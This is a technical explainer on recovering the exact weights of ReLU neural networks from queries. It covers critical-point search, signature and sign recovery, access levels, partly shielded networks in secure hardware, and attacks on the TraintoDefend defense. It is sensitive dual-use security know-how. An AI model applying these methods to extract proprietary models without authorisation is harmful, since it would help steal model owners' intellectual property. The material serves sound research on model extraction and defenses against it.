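# Recovering the weights of ReLU layers from the inputs where neurons switch

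## Background: ReLU networks and what can be recovered from them

Model extraction means copying a machine learning model by querying it, without access to its parameters. The usual method is to train a second network on the first one's outputs, but this limits how closely the copy can match the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, trained copies of a small image classifier with the original's random seeds, so that only GPU non-determinism could make them differ. The copies still agreed with the original on 93.7% of test images and about 66% of random inputs.

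The other way is to compute the weights directly. This works on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, because these networks are piecewise linear, and the borders between the linear pieces show where individual neurons switch on or off. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) sent about three million queries to a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters. In under an hour, they recovered every weight to within two billionths, apart from some ambiguities that no query can resolve.

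### Layers, neurons and linear regions

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum z through an activation function. The ReLU is the function max(z, 0): positive values pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. A neuron is active when its z is positive and inactive when it is negative. Neurons that read the same list side by side form a layer, so the weights of a layer make up a matrix A with one row per neuron, and its biases a vector b. In a fully connected layer every neuron reads every output of the layer before. With r hidden layers, and h₀ = x as the input, the network computes

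hₖ = ReLU(Aₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, r, and then f(x) = Aᵣ₊₁hᵣ + bᵣ₊₁.

The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The usual shorthand for an architecture is its list of layer widths, so the digit network above is 784-128-1, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

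A 2-2-1 network is enough to show most of what matters:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4).

Its hidden layer has weight rows (3, −1) and (1, 2) and biases 1 and −4. The output weights are 2 and −1, and the output bias is zero. The first neuron switches on the line x₂ = 3x₁ + 1, and the second switches on the line x₂ = 2 − x₁/2. These lines cross at (2/7, 13/7) and divide the plane into four regions, and the network's output has a different formula in each.

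| First neuron | Second neuron | f in this part | Gradient | A point in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 5x₁ − 4x₂ + 6 | (5, −4) | (2, 2) |
| active | inactive | 6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 | (6, −2) | (0, 0) |
| inactive | active | −x₁ − 2x₂ + 4 | (−1, −2) | (0, 3) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Each part is a linear region, a set of inputs on which the same neurons are active. Inside a region the ReLUs only keep or delete, so a diagonal matrix Iₖ, with a 1 for each active neuron of layer k and a 0 for each inactive one, can take their place. The whole network then collapses to

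f(x) = Aᵣ₊₁IᵣAᵣ ⋯ I₁A₁x + β = Γx + β,

which is affine: a linear map plus a constant. The same holds for the first k layers alone, and the matrix IₖAₖ ⋯ I₁A₁ is their local linear map. It differs from region to region, and it loses information. At the origin, where the second neuron is inactive, the local linear map of the example has the rows (3, −1) and (0, 0), so no small change of the input gets through the second neuron at all. In deeper networks this loss is the source of much of the trouble.

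A critical point is an input at which exactly one neuron's z is zero. Every point on the two lines is critical except their crossing, where both neurons' z values are zero. A neuron's critical points make up its critical hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the input space and is therefore a line here. The gradient jumps when the input crosses this hyperplane. In the table, the jump across the first line is (6, −2) − (0, 0) on one side of the second line and (5, −4) − (−1, −2) on the other, and both equal (6, −2). This is the first neuron's weight row (3, −1) times its output weight 2. The contributions of all other neurons cancel in the subtraction. Most of the published attacks consist mainly of measuring this jump accurately.

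For neurons beyond the first layer, the set of inputs where a neuron switches is flat only in pieces. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds the two hidden outputs and subtracts 3. Where only the first hidden neuron is active, it switches on the line x₂ = 3x₁ − 2. Where both are active, it switches on the line x₂ = 6 − 4x₁. The two pieces meet at a kink at (8/7, 10/7), which lies on the second hidden neuron's line. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, call such a set a bent hyperplane. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, use "hyperplane" only for the flat set in the layer's own input space, and call the corresponding set of network inputs an activation boundary. An input lies on the bent set exactly when the values that reach the layer lie on the flat one.

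### What queries cannot reveal

Different weights can give the same function, and queries cannot distinguish between them. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the example, along with their output weights, leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive constant c and dividing its output weight by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). For example, 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) is the same as ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ + 2). Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, write this rescaling for a whole layer using a diagonal matrix D with positive entries, replacing Aₖ and bₖ by DAₖ and Dbₖ, and Aₖ₊₁ by Aₖ₊₁D⁻¹. The output layer cannot be rescaled this way, because no later layer could undo the change. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add two more changes that preserve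 the function: merging neurons with identical weights and biases, and deleting a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero.

Every architecture has some networks for which reordering neurons and rescaling their weights are the only changes that preserve the network's function. But Rolnick and Körding show that a non-negligible set of networks (one with positive measure) has further equivalents. A recovered network may therefore be correct even if its weights don't match the original's after sorting and rescaling, so it is safer to compare the functions the two networks compute.

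A negative factor changes the function, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). Instead, ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. If we replace the first neuron's row by (−3, 1) and its bias by −1, the critical line and the gradient's jump of (6, −2) across it stay the same, but the function is off by 2(3x₁ − x₂ + 1). At the origin, for example, it gives 0 instead of 2. The bend at the line therefore fixes the neuron's weights up to a factor but does not determine which side is active.

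This is why the literature splits the task in two. The first part is to recover the signature, which is the weight vector up to an unknown nonzero factor. The common convention divides the vector by its first entry, which gives (1, −1/3) and (1, 2) in the example. Abad and colleagues instead scale it to length one, which avoids dividing by a weight close to zero, and make its first nonzero entry positive. The bias then follows from any critical point x* of a first-layer neuron with weight vector a, since b = −a·x*, with the same unknown factor on both sides. The second part is to recover the sign, one bit per neuron that determines which side of the critical hyperplane is active. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible sign combinations, and until the work of Canales-Martínez and colleagues the general method was to try them.

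Some networks are also hard to recover for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a class of ReLU networks, 3k neurons wide, whose output is nonzero on at most one input in pᵏ, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. Finding such an input takes on the order of pᵏ queries, which is 2⁸⁰ for 8-bit pixels and a width of only 30. No attack can therefore be guaranteed to work on every ReLU network, and the published attacks rely on trained networks being different from these. They mostly are, although some contain neurons that almost never switch.

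### Assumptions and access levels

Carlini and colleagues set out the conditions of their attack in 2020, and Tang and colleagues were still working under much the same ones in September 2026:

- The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the width of each.
- The attacker may query any real-valued input, however little it resembles the training data.
- The network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The mathematical analysis usually goes further and takes the arithmetic to be exact.
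- Every layer is fully connected, and a ReLU follows every hidden one.

Of these conditions, Carlini and colleagues regarded only the ReLU as fundamental, because a smooth activation function has no critical points, though other piecewise-linear functions would also work. Later experiments succeeded without the first condition, a known architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and check the attack's output. If the guess is too large by m, the weight vectors that the attack finds for the next layer end in exactly m zeros. They recovered whole networks this way, so keeping the architecture secret is weak protection. The second and third conditions look harder to meet in practice. A service that accepts only 8-bit images violates the second. As for the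 third, many deployed models run in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, where Abad and colleagues have begun to test signature recovery.

Papers on the sign step usually assume that all earlier layers have already been recovered and that the signatures of the current layer are known and distinct. Finding the signs of layer 8 under these assumptions does not show that anyone has reached layer 8 starting from the input.

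Attacks also differ in what the attacker sees in return for a query. Jagielski and colleagues distinguished five levels of access, which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues number S1 to S5 in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The last column shows the answer at each level from a three-class network with logits of 2.0 for dog, 1.0 for car and 0.1 for frog.

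| Level | What a query returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | the most likely class | dog |
| S2 | that class and its probability | dog 0.659 |
| S3 | the k most likely classes and their probabilities | dog 0.659, car 0.242 (k = 2) |
| S4 | the probabilities of all classes | 0.659, 0.242, 0.099 |
| S5 | the raw outputs | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 |

Soft-label access gives the attacker numerical outputs, and most of the literature assumes S5, the raw logits. In principle, the attacker loses little if only the probabilities are available (S4). The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference of the two logits, which is also piecewise affine. Hard-label access (S1) is far more restrictive. With two classes, each query yields a single bit, and the attacker can cross a critical hyperplane without seeing any change in the output. Attacks that use only labels exist, but they have to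 work from the shape of the decision boundary.

### Origins

Researchers studied how to learn a network by querying it before ReLUs became popular. Baum and Lang (1990), in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, describe a proof by Baum, published in 1991, about two-layer networks of threshold units, whose outputs jump between two values. Fitting such a network to given examples is NP-hard, but a learner that can choose its queries can do it approximately in polynomial time for up to four hidden units. In tests, the method also learned random networks with 200 hidden units. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that for networks with the smooth tanh activation, the outputs at all possible inputs determine the architecture and weights, up to symmetries. The proof did not provide a practical way to recover them.

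Modern work on recovering ReLU networks began with Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018). *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* examines the risk posed by services that explain their predictions by publishing gradients. It considers one hidden layer of h neurons without biases, with linearly independent weight rows. If two nearby points have different gradients, a neuron's critical hyperplane lies between them, and the difference of the gradients is that neuron's weight row times its output weight, up to sign. A binary search along a random line finds such pairs, and a system of linear equations then gives the signs. The method therefore already has two stages, recovering the weights up to sign and then finding the signs. About h log h queries are enough, whatever the number of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues estimated the gradients from small differences between outputs, and built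 the first attack of this kind that worked in practice, still for one hidden layer. Rolnick and Körding extended recovery to deeper networks by using the bends in neurons' boundaries. They proved that, outside a negligible set of networks and under a mild condition on the regions, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, so the layer of each neuron can be determined from the geometry alone. Their theory covers any depth, provided that the boundaries of connected neurons intersect. Their experiments recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks.

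In 2020 Carlini and colleagues argued that recovering a network's weights from queries is a cryptanalysis problem. A block cipher uses a secret key to turn plaintexts into ciphertexts, and its designers expect the key to stay secret even if an attacker chooses the plaintexts. A network's weights are likewise secret, and an attacker who can query the network chooses its inputs. Both also alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, so the ReLUs correspond to a cipher's S-boxes (its fixed substitution tables) and the weights to its round keys. Cryptographers needed decades to build ciphers that withstand such attacks, so it would be surprising if networks, which nobody designs to withstand them, did so anyway.

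"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" (2020) lists three ways in which attacking a network differs from attacking a cipher. Telling a cipher apart from a random function already counts as a break, but an attack on a network must recover parameters. Networks map many inputs to few outputs, which makes them more like keyed checksums than ciphers. They also compute with rounded real numbers instead of in finite fields, so errors arise and grow from layer to layer. A fourth difference helps the attacker, because two nearby inputs usually fall in the same linear region and give nearby outputs, while a good cipher scatters them. The analogy still suggested the plan of recovering the first layer, peeling it off, and attacking the next as though it were the first. The 2020 attack used this plan to recover a 10-20-20-1 network from about 140,000 queries. Rolnick and Körding's method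 had failed on that architecture in ten attempts, using about 34 million queries.

### Networks partly inside secure hardware

The attacks above treat the whole network as a closed box, but an attacker who owns the device running the model may be able to see part of the network. A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. Running an entire large network inside a TEE is slow, so a developer may put only some consecutive layers there, called the shielded block, and leave the rest exposed. The owner can then read the exposed weights and the boundary activations, which are the values that enter and leave the block. Some designs would let the owner feed the block any values (chosen-input access). Others would accept only values that the exposed earlier layers produce (observed-input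 access), and if those layers end in a ReLU, these values are never negative.

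## Finding the inputs where a neuron switches

Every attack in this family starts by collecting critical points, the inputs where a neuron switches. This was the first step in 2020 and still is in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026). An attacker who receives the raw outputs can find these points by moving along a straight line and looking for bends in them, while one who sees only the predicted class has to search along the decision boundary.

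### Searching along a line

The attacker picks a random point x₀ and a random direction v, and queries the network at points x₀ + tv with t between −T and T. Along this line the network's output depends only on t, and its graph is a chain of straight segments that meet where neurons switch. The attacker computes the slope at any point x on the line from two nearby queries, as (f(x + εv) − f(x))/ε for a small step ε.

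If the slopes at the two ends of the interval differ, at least one neuron switches between them. The attacker halves the interval, compares the slopes at the ends of each half, and keeps halving wherever they differ. In the basic version that Carlini and colleagues describe, the attacker drops an interval as soon as the slopes at its ends agree.

This can miss switching points because two bends can cancel. In the running example, f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), both neurons switch on along the straight path from (−2, 0) to (2, 5), yet the slope is 0 at both ends. The output falls from 0 to −4, so the slope cannot be 0 throughout. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore also check the midpoint. If the graph were straight, the output there would be the average of the two end values, −2, but it is −1. Since a bent graph can pass through the average by accident, they also compare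 the slopes at the ends with those on either side of the midpoint.

The range T also matters. A first-layer neuron has a flat critical hyperplane, so an infinite line crosses it exactly once unless the two are parallel, but a short segment may not reach it. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) searched a box extending 1,000 units from the origin along each input, far beyond any real image, so that few neurons would stay on or off throughout the box.

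Bisection can locate the critical point, but it is slow. Each halving of the interval adds one bit of precision, so 40 bits take about 40 rounds.

### Computing the crossing directly

If only one neuron switches between a and b, the graph has just two straight pieces, and the attacker can calculate where they meet. With slopes mₐ and m_b at the two ends, the lines through the ends cross at

x* = a + (f(b) − f(a) − m_b(b − a)) / (mₐ − m_b),

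and the predicted output there is f(a) + mₐ(x* − a). One more query shows whether the true output agrees. Four queries for the values and slopes at the ends, plus one for the check, replace the long series of halvings.

On the line x₂ = 1 of the running example, from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1, the end values are 0 and 6 and the slopes are also 0 and 6. The formula gives x* = −1 + (6 − 0 − 12)/(0 − 6) = 0, with a predicted output of 0. The true output at (0, 1) is 0 as well, so this is a critical point, and it does lie on the first neuron's line x₂ = 3x₁ + 1. (Anyone working from the appendix of *Navigating the Deep* should know that the formula printed there has a − b in the denominator instead of mₐ − m_b. That would put the crossing at x₁ = 2.)

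The check can also detect an interval with two crossings. Suppose the second neuron's output weight were +1 instead of −1. Between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 3, the slope would go from 0 to 6 to 7. The lines extended from the two ends would meet at x₁ = 2/7 with a predicted output of 0, but the true output there would be 12/7. The attacker sees the mismatch, halves the interval and tries again.

With the actual weight of −1, the check gives the wrong answer. The slope goes from 0 to 6 to 5, and the end lines meet at x₁ = −0.4, again with a predicted output of 0. The true output is also 0, because this point is still on the graph's first segment, so the check passes even though no neuron switches there. An attacker who relied on this check alone would record a false critical point and miss the real ones at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2.

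The check can wrongly pass when an interval contains two bends, one upward and one downward. The end lines then meet outside the stretch between the bends, and the check passes if they still meet inside the interval. If both bends go the same way, the end lines meet between them and the check catches the error. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron always bends the output upward if its output weight is positive and downward if it is negative, so mixed pairs should be common. For intervals with two bends, the condition for failure is therefore less unusual than Carlini and colleagues suggested. They knew that the check could fail, but called such cases pathological and wrote that they do not occur in practice.

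Canales-Martínez and colleagues closed this gap by also requiring that x* lie inside the interval and that the slopes just to its left and right differ. Here is the complete test on the line x₂ = 1.

| Interval for x₁ | End slopes | x* | Predicted output | True output | Slopes beside x* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | 0 and 5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | halve the interval |
| −1 to 1 | 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 6 | critical point |
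| 1 to 3 | 6 and 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 and 5 | critical point |

In exact arithmetic, any point that passes is a real bend. The search can overlook other bends in the same interval, but only if the end lines meet exactly on one of them. Liu and colleagues mention these conditions, but their experiments used the simpler check and still recovered most of the weights of networks with eight hidden layers. A false point probably does limited damage, because the output does not bend there and measurements there give no consistent weights.

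### How many points the attacker needs

Random lines hit neurons in random order, so some neurons turn up many times before others turn up once. If each new point is equally likely to belong to any of N neurons, this is the coupon-collector problem, and the attacker needs N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) points on average to see every neuron once. This number grows like N log N. For a 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, which has eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, N = 64 and the average is about 300 points. Carlini and colleagues ask for many more than N log N points so that every neuron appears at least twice, because they recognize a first-layer neuron by two points that give the same weights.

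In practice the chances are far from equal. On that architecture, Liu and colleagues collected 500 points to attack the first layer and 3,000 for each later one. Recovering the first layer's signatures took about 3.2 million queries, or some 6,300 per point. This count includes both the search and the measurements at each point found, where the attacker has to measure the bend in enough directions to turn it into weights. With 784 inputs, those measurements take thousands of queries per point.

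The query counts that Carlini and colleagues report for complete attacks also depend heavily on the network's shape. They used about 24 queries per weight on a 784-32-1 network, 92 on an 80-40-20-1 network and more than 300 on a 10-10-10-1 network. The first figure is low because that network has a wide input layer, so each first-layer critical point yields 784 weights at once.

Carlini and colleagues avoid repeatedly finding neurons the attacker has already recovered. They calculate where those neurons switch along the line, which requires no queries, then cut the line at those points and search each piece separately. In the example, an attacker who already knows the first neuron cuts the line x₂ = 1 at x₁ = 0. Only one bend remains between 0 and 3, and the first attempt finds it at x₁ = 2. For first-layer neurons, this works even before the attacker knows their signs, but errors in the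 recovered weights shift the calculated switching points away from the true ones.

### Neurons that rarely switch

A neuron that is off everywhere in the search region has no critical points there, so searching along more lines won't find it. If a neuron is on only in one small corner, a line must pass through that corner to hit its critical points. Canales-Martínez and colleagues met this problem in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images. Their method for finding signs used 200 critical points per neuron, which took around 110 seconds to collect, compared with 10 seconds in a network of similar size with random weights. They attributed the slowdown to neurons that were always or almost always off, and to input changes being able to move the trained network's internal values in fewer independent directions. Most of the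 neurons they list from the seventh hidden layer needed 130 to 150 seconds, but the slowest needed 597.

How rarely a neuron is active does not fully predict how hard it is to find inputs where it switches. Liu and colleagues found no clear correlation between the number of critical points they gathered for a neuron and how close it was to being always on or always off. One likely reason is that a line has to hit the boundary of the active region, and a thin region can have a large boundary. Even in their very large box, only 57 of the 64 hidden neurons of the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network switched at all. With the CIFAR-10 architecture, some neurons would have needed too many queries to reach 200 critical points, so they capped the search at a million points in total.

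Missing such a neuron often makes little difference to the accuracy of the attacker's copy. A neuron that is off throughout the search region adds nothing to the output there, and one that is always on acts as a linear map, which the later layers of the copy can absorb. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on neurons in freshly initialized networks but not in trained ones. Missing a neuron that is almost always off matters more, because the copy is then wrong on the few inputs that activate it. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) still misses these almost-dead neurons, along with dead ones, but recovers all the others.

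### Badly placed points

Finding a bend does not guarantee a good estimate of where it is. The slopes at the ends of the interval come from small differences between outputs, so they carry rounding errors, and the calculated crossing shifts accordingly. If the slope at a is off by a small amount δ, the crossing moves by about

δ(x* − a)/(m_b − mₐ).

The denominator is the change of slope at the bend. On the line x₂ = 1, the first neuron changes the slope by 6 and the second by only 1. An error of 0.001 in the slope one unit to the left of the bend moves the first neuron's computed critical point by about 0.00017 and the second neuron's by about 0.001. Liu and colleagues call places with a small change of slope flat regions, even though the graph may be steep there.

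A bend can be slight because the neuron has little influence on the output, or because the line meets the neuron's hyperplane at a shallow angle. In the second case, another line through the same hyperplane may give a much better point. Liu and colleagues sort their critical points by the size of the slope change and use only those with a large change when they refine a neuron's weights. They report that this makes little difference at width 8 but a significant one in wider networks. Their example is a threefold gain in precision on a first layer, but they attribute it to a model they define elsewhere as having width 8, so it is unclear which network the figure is for.

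### Screening points by their geometry

Most of the points from a random search belong to layers that the attacker is not yet working on. The usual procedure measures the weights at every point before grouping the results that belong together. With d₀ inputs, this takes on the order of N log N · d₀ queries. *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (Duan and Tang, 2026), a preprint from May, avoids most of these measurements by searching on three parallel lines in the same plane.

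In the running example, along the lines x₂ = 0, 1 and 2, the first hidden neuron switches at x₁ = −1/3, 0 and 1/3, and the second at x₁ = 4, 2 and 0. Both sequences are evenly spaced because a flat hyperplane cuts the plane in a straight line. The second-layer neuron from the background section, which sums the two hidden outputs and subtracts 3, switches at x₁ = 2/3, 1 and 1. A straight line through the first two points would reach x₁ = 4/3 on the third line, so the boundary must bend and the neuron cannot belong to the first layer. The attacker learns this from the switching positions alone, without measuring any weights.

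For first-layer neurons, Duan and Tang reduce the number of queries to the order of d₁ · d₀, where d₁ is the width of the first hidden layer. The query count no longer depends on the total number of neurons. If the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons, they can use a similar method for the second layer. They search on three line segments inside a region where all first-layer neurons are active. No first-layer neuron switches there, so the boundaries of second-layer neurons are flat too.

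On a 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, recovering the signatures of the first hidden layer took 1.7% of the time and 3.2% of the queries that earlier methods needed. The second layer took 3.7% of the time and 0.1% of the queries. The 3.2% is close to what the two formulas predict, since 8 is 3% of 64 · ln 64.

In their abstract, Duan and Tang describe their baselines only as "existing methods" for the times and "state-of-the-art approaches" for the queries. The most likely candidate is the EUROCRYPT 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, which they cite as the first to recover an eight-layer network and which used the same architecture. That attack used about 19 million queries on the second layer, so 0.1% would be roughly 19,000. The savings apply to the two layers nearest the input, which earlier attacks could already recover. From the third layer on, the attacker still has to separate points from different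 layers by other means.

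## Recovering the first layer from its critical points

Knowing an input where a neuron switches is not enough to determine the neuron's weights. To find them, the attacker queries the network a short step to either side of this critical point, in one direction after another, and measures how much the output's slope changes across the point.

### Why the bend isolates one neuron

Take a network with one hidden layer and a critical point x* of one neuron, with weight vector a and output weight c. For a direction Δ and a small step ε, the second difference of the output is

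S(Δ) = f(x* + εΔ) + f(x* − εΔ) − 2f(x*).

The output is a weighted sum over the hidden neurons plus a constant, so S splits into one share per neuron. The constant drops out. A neuron that is inactive at all three points contributes nothing. A neuron that is active at all three has some value z at x*, and z + d and z − d on the two sides. These add up to 2z, so its share is zero as well. Only the neuron that switches at x* is left. Its value is 0 there, and ε(a·Δ) and −ε(a·Δ) on the two sides. The ReLU keeps the positive one and deletes the negative one, which gives

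S(Δ) = ε·c·|a·Δ|.

This holds only if no other neuron switches within the step. Carlini and colleagues give a sufficient bound on the step size, which is the smallest absolute value of any other neuron at x*, divided by the sum of the absolute weights in the layer. In the running example, f = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4), the first neuron has a critical point at (0, 1), where the second neuron's value is −2. The absolute weights add up to 7, so any step below 2/7 is safe. An attacker doesn't know these numbers in advance and has to pick a step by trial. Rounding errors rule out very small steps.

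The following measurements at (0, 1) and (2, 1) use a step of 0.01. The point (2, 1) is a critical point of the second neuron.

| Critical point | Output there | Step | Output ahead | Output behind | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | along x₁ | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | along x₂ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | along both | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| (2, 1) | 12 | along x₁ | 12.05 | 11.94 | −0.01 |
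| (2, 1) | 12 | along x₂ | 11.96 | 12.02 | −0.02 |
| (2, 1) | 12 | along both | 12.01 | 11.96 | −0.03 |

At (2, 1) the first neuron is active and accounts for almost all of the output, but it has no effect on the last column.

### Ratios and relative signs

A step along one axis changes the neuron's input in proportion to that axis's weight, so the second differences at (0, 1) are 0.01 · c · |a₁| = 0.06 and 0.01 · c · |a₂| = 0.02. Dividing the first by the second cancels the step size and the unknown c, which gives |a₁/a₂| = 3. The attacker now knows the relative sizes of the weights but not whether their signs agree.

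The step along both axes shows whether the two weights have the same sign. If they do, the size of its second difference is the sum of the sizes for the two single-axis steps. If the signs are opposite, it is the difference between them. At (0, 1) the diagonal step gives 0.04 = 0.06 − 0.02, so the weights are (3, −1) up to a factor. At (2, 1) the sizes add up, 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so the weights are (1, 2) up to a factor. The minus signs in that half of the table come from the second neuron's negative output weight. They don't determine the neuron's overall sign, which has to be found separately.

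The diagonal can also be used to check the step size. With a step of 1 at (0, 1), the three second differences are 6, 2 and 3. Since 3 is neither 6 + 2 nor 6 − 2, another neuron must have switched within that step, and the second one did.

For a layer with d₀ inputs, the attacker compares every other axis with one reference axis. This takes one query at x*, two per axis and two per combined step, or 4d₀ − 1 in total, which is 7 in the example and 3,135 for a 784-pixel image. A reference weight close to zero makes every comparison unreliable, because the gap between the "same sign" and "opposite sign" outcomes is twice the smaller of the two single differences. It also makes the ratios less accurate, because its relative error passes to every weight divided by it. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimate the error for each possible reference and use the one with the lowest estimate.

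In the idealized version of their attack, Carlini and colleagues keep the relative signs from the start. They first step off the hyperplane in one fixed direction, to (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) in the example, and measure the slope along x₂ at both points. The slopes are −2 and 0, and their difference keeps its sign. But measuring each slope requires a second, much smaller step, because moving up from (0.01, 1) by more than 0.03 would cross the neuron's line again. Stepping to both sides along the measured direction avoids this and allows steps that are orders of magnitude larger, which matters in floating-point arithmetic, but it requires the extra round of diagonal steps.

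A network with several outputs gives more information from the same queries. The slope of each output changes at x* by |a·Δ| times a constant that differs between outputs, so each output gives a separate estimate of the signature. Abad and colleagues arrange the changes of slope in a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. In exact arithmetic this matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. They use the best rank-one approximation of the measured matrix as their estimate, which averages out some of the rounding error. When the neuron is in the last hidden layer, the columns of the matrix also give its output weights, up to a factor.

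### The bias

Once the attacker knows the weights, the bias is b = −a·x*. For the first neuron, the weights (3, −1) and the point (0, 1) give b = −(0 − 1) = 1. If the attacker has scaled the weights to (1, −1/3), the bias is 1/3 instead. For the second neuron, the weights (1, 2) and the point (2, 1) give b = −4.

Computing the bias requires no further queries, but an error in any weight shifts the bias by that error times the matching coordinate of x*. If x* is a thousand units from the origin, an error of a millionth in a weight can cause an error of a thousandth in the bias.

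Jagielski and colleagues ran into this problem. About one in 10,000 of their slope measurements failed and produced a badly wrong weight, so a network with 100,000 weights should have about ten of them. A wrong weight affects the neuron only when the corresponding input coordinate is nonzero, but it also leads to a wrong bias, which affects the neuron on every input. They corrected much of the resulting error by holding the first-layer weights at their recovered values and training the biases and the output layer with gradient descent. After this training, the copies agreed with the originals on every test image for networks with 100,000 parameters, and on 99.31% of them for networks with 400,000.

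### Telling first-layer neurons from deeper ones

The same measurement works for the first layer of a network with more hidden layers. Close to a critical point of a first-layer neuron, no later neuron switches, so the rest of the network acts as an affine function of the first layer's outputs. The formula for S has the same form, but c is now the slope of the final output with respect to this neuron's output. That slope changes from one critical point to another because different later neurons are active, but the ratios between the weights stay the same.

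A random search also returns critical points of deeper neurons, so Carlini and colleagues keep only the signatures that appear at more than one point. Two critical points of a deeper neuron usually give different signatures, because the procedure measures a mixture of first-layer weights at these points, and the mixture depends on which first-layer neurons are active.

For example, the second-layer neuron from the background section adds the two hidden outputs and subtracts 3. A measurement at one of its critical points gives (3, −1) where only the first hidden neuron is active and (4, 1) where both are. These vectors are not multiples of each other, so the two points do not match. But (3, −1) does match the first hidden neuron's signature, because only that neuron contributes to the second-layer neuron's input there. The bias distinguishes the two neurons, since it is −2 for the second-layer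 neuron and 1 for the first hidden neuron.

Rounding makes even true matches inexact, so Carlini and colleagues link two recovered vectors if more than log d₀ of their entries agree to within 10⁻⁵, and treat each connected group of vectors as one neuron. An attacker who knows that the layer has n neurons can then keep the n largest groups, which is how Shen and colleagues describe the standard procedure.

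Later work found two weaknesses in this test. Points from deeper layers can agree with each other more often than the 2020 attack assumed, which becomes a serious obstacle further into the network. The test can also group vectors wrongly in the first layer. In a network with 784 inputs, it links two vectors if ten entries match, regardless of the other 774, so it may merge two neurons with similar weights. Groups can also grow by chaining, where one vector is linked to a second and the second to a third that has little in common with the first.

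TraintoDefend, a defense that trains neurons to have similar weights, benefited from this. Its designers expected similar neurons to switch at the same moment, so that no measurement could separate them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reports that similar weights do not guarantee this, and that an attacker can still measure such neurons one by one. The attack failed at the grouping stage instead. An attacker can fix this by fitting one scale factor to all the entries that two vectors share, checking how well every entry agrees under it, and applying the same factor to the biases. This is a better default even when there is no defense, since trained networks may contain similar neurons.

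### The one-hidden-layer results of 2020

Jagielski et al. and Carlini et al. both tested their attacks on digit-recognition networks with one hidden layer. Carlini et al. also ran the earlier attack by Jagielski et al., so the two can be compared directly. The output errors in the table are upper bounds that hold for every input in the tested region.

| Network | Attack | Queries | Largest weight error | Worst-case output error |
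|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2¹⁸·² (300,000) | 0.31 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁹·² (600,000) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2²⁰·² (1.2 million) | 0.29 | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2²¹·⁵ (3 million) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last figure is close to 2⁻²⁵, for a network with about 100,000 parameters. A copy with an output error as large as 34 can still give the right label for almost all test images. Jagielski and colleagues had reported that their copies of networks this size gave the same label as the original on 99.98% of test images, even without the repair by training. The label changes only if a different logit becomes the largest, and test images cover a tiny part of the input space. Their recovered weights were also precise to 23 bits on average. The large errors in the table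 probably come from the rare failed measurements, which hardly affect an average but determine the maximum.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that second differences alone give the later attack about twenty bits of precision, an error of roughly a millionth. They reached the higher precision shown in the table with a separate refinement step.

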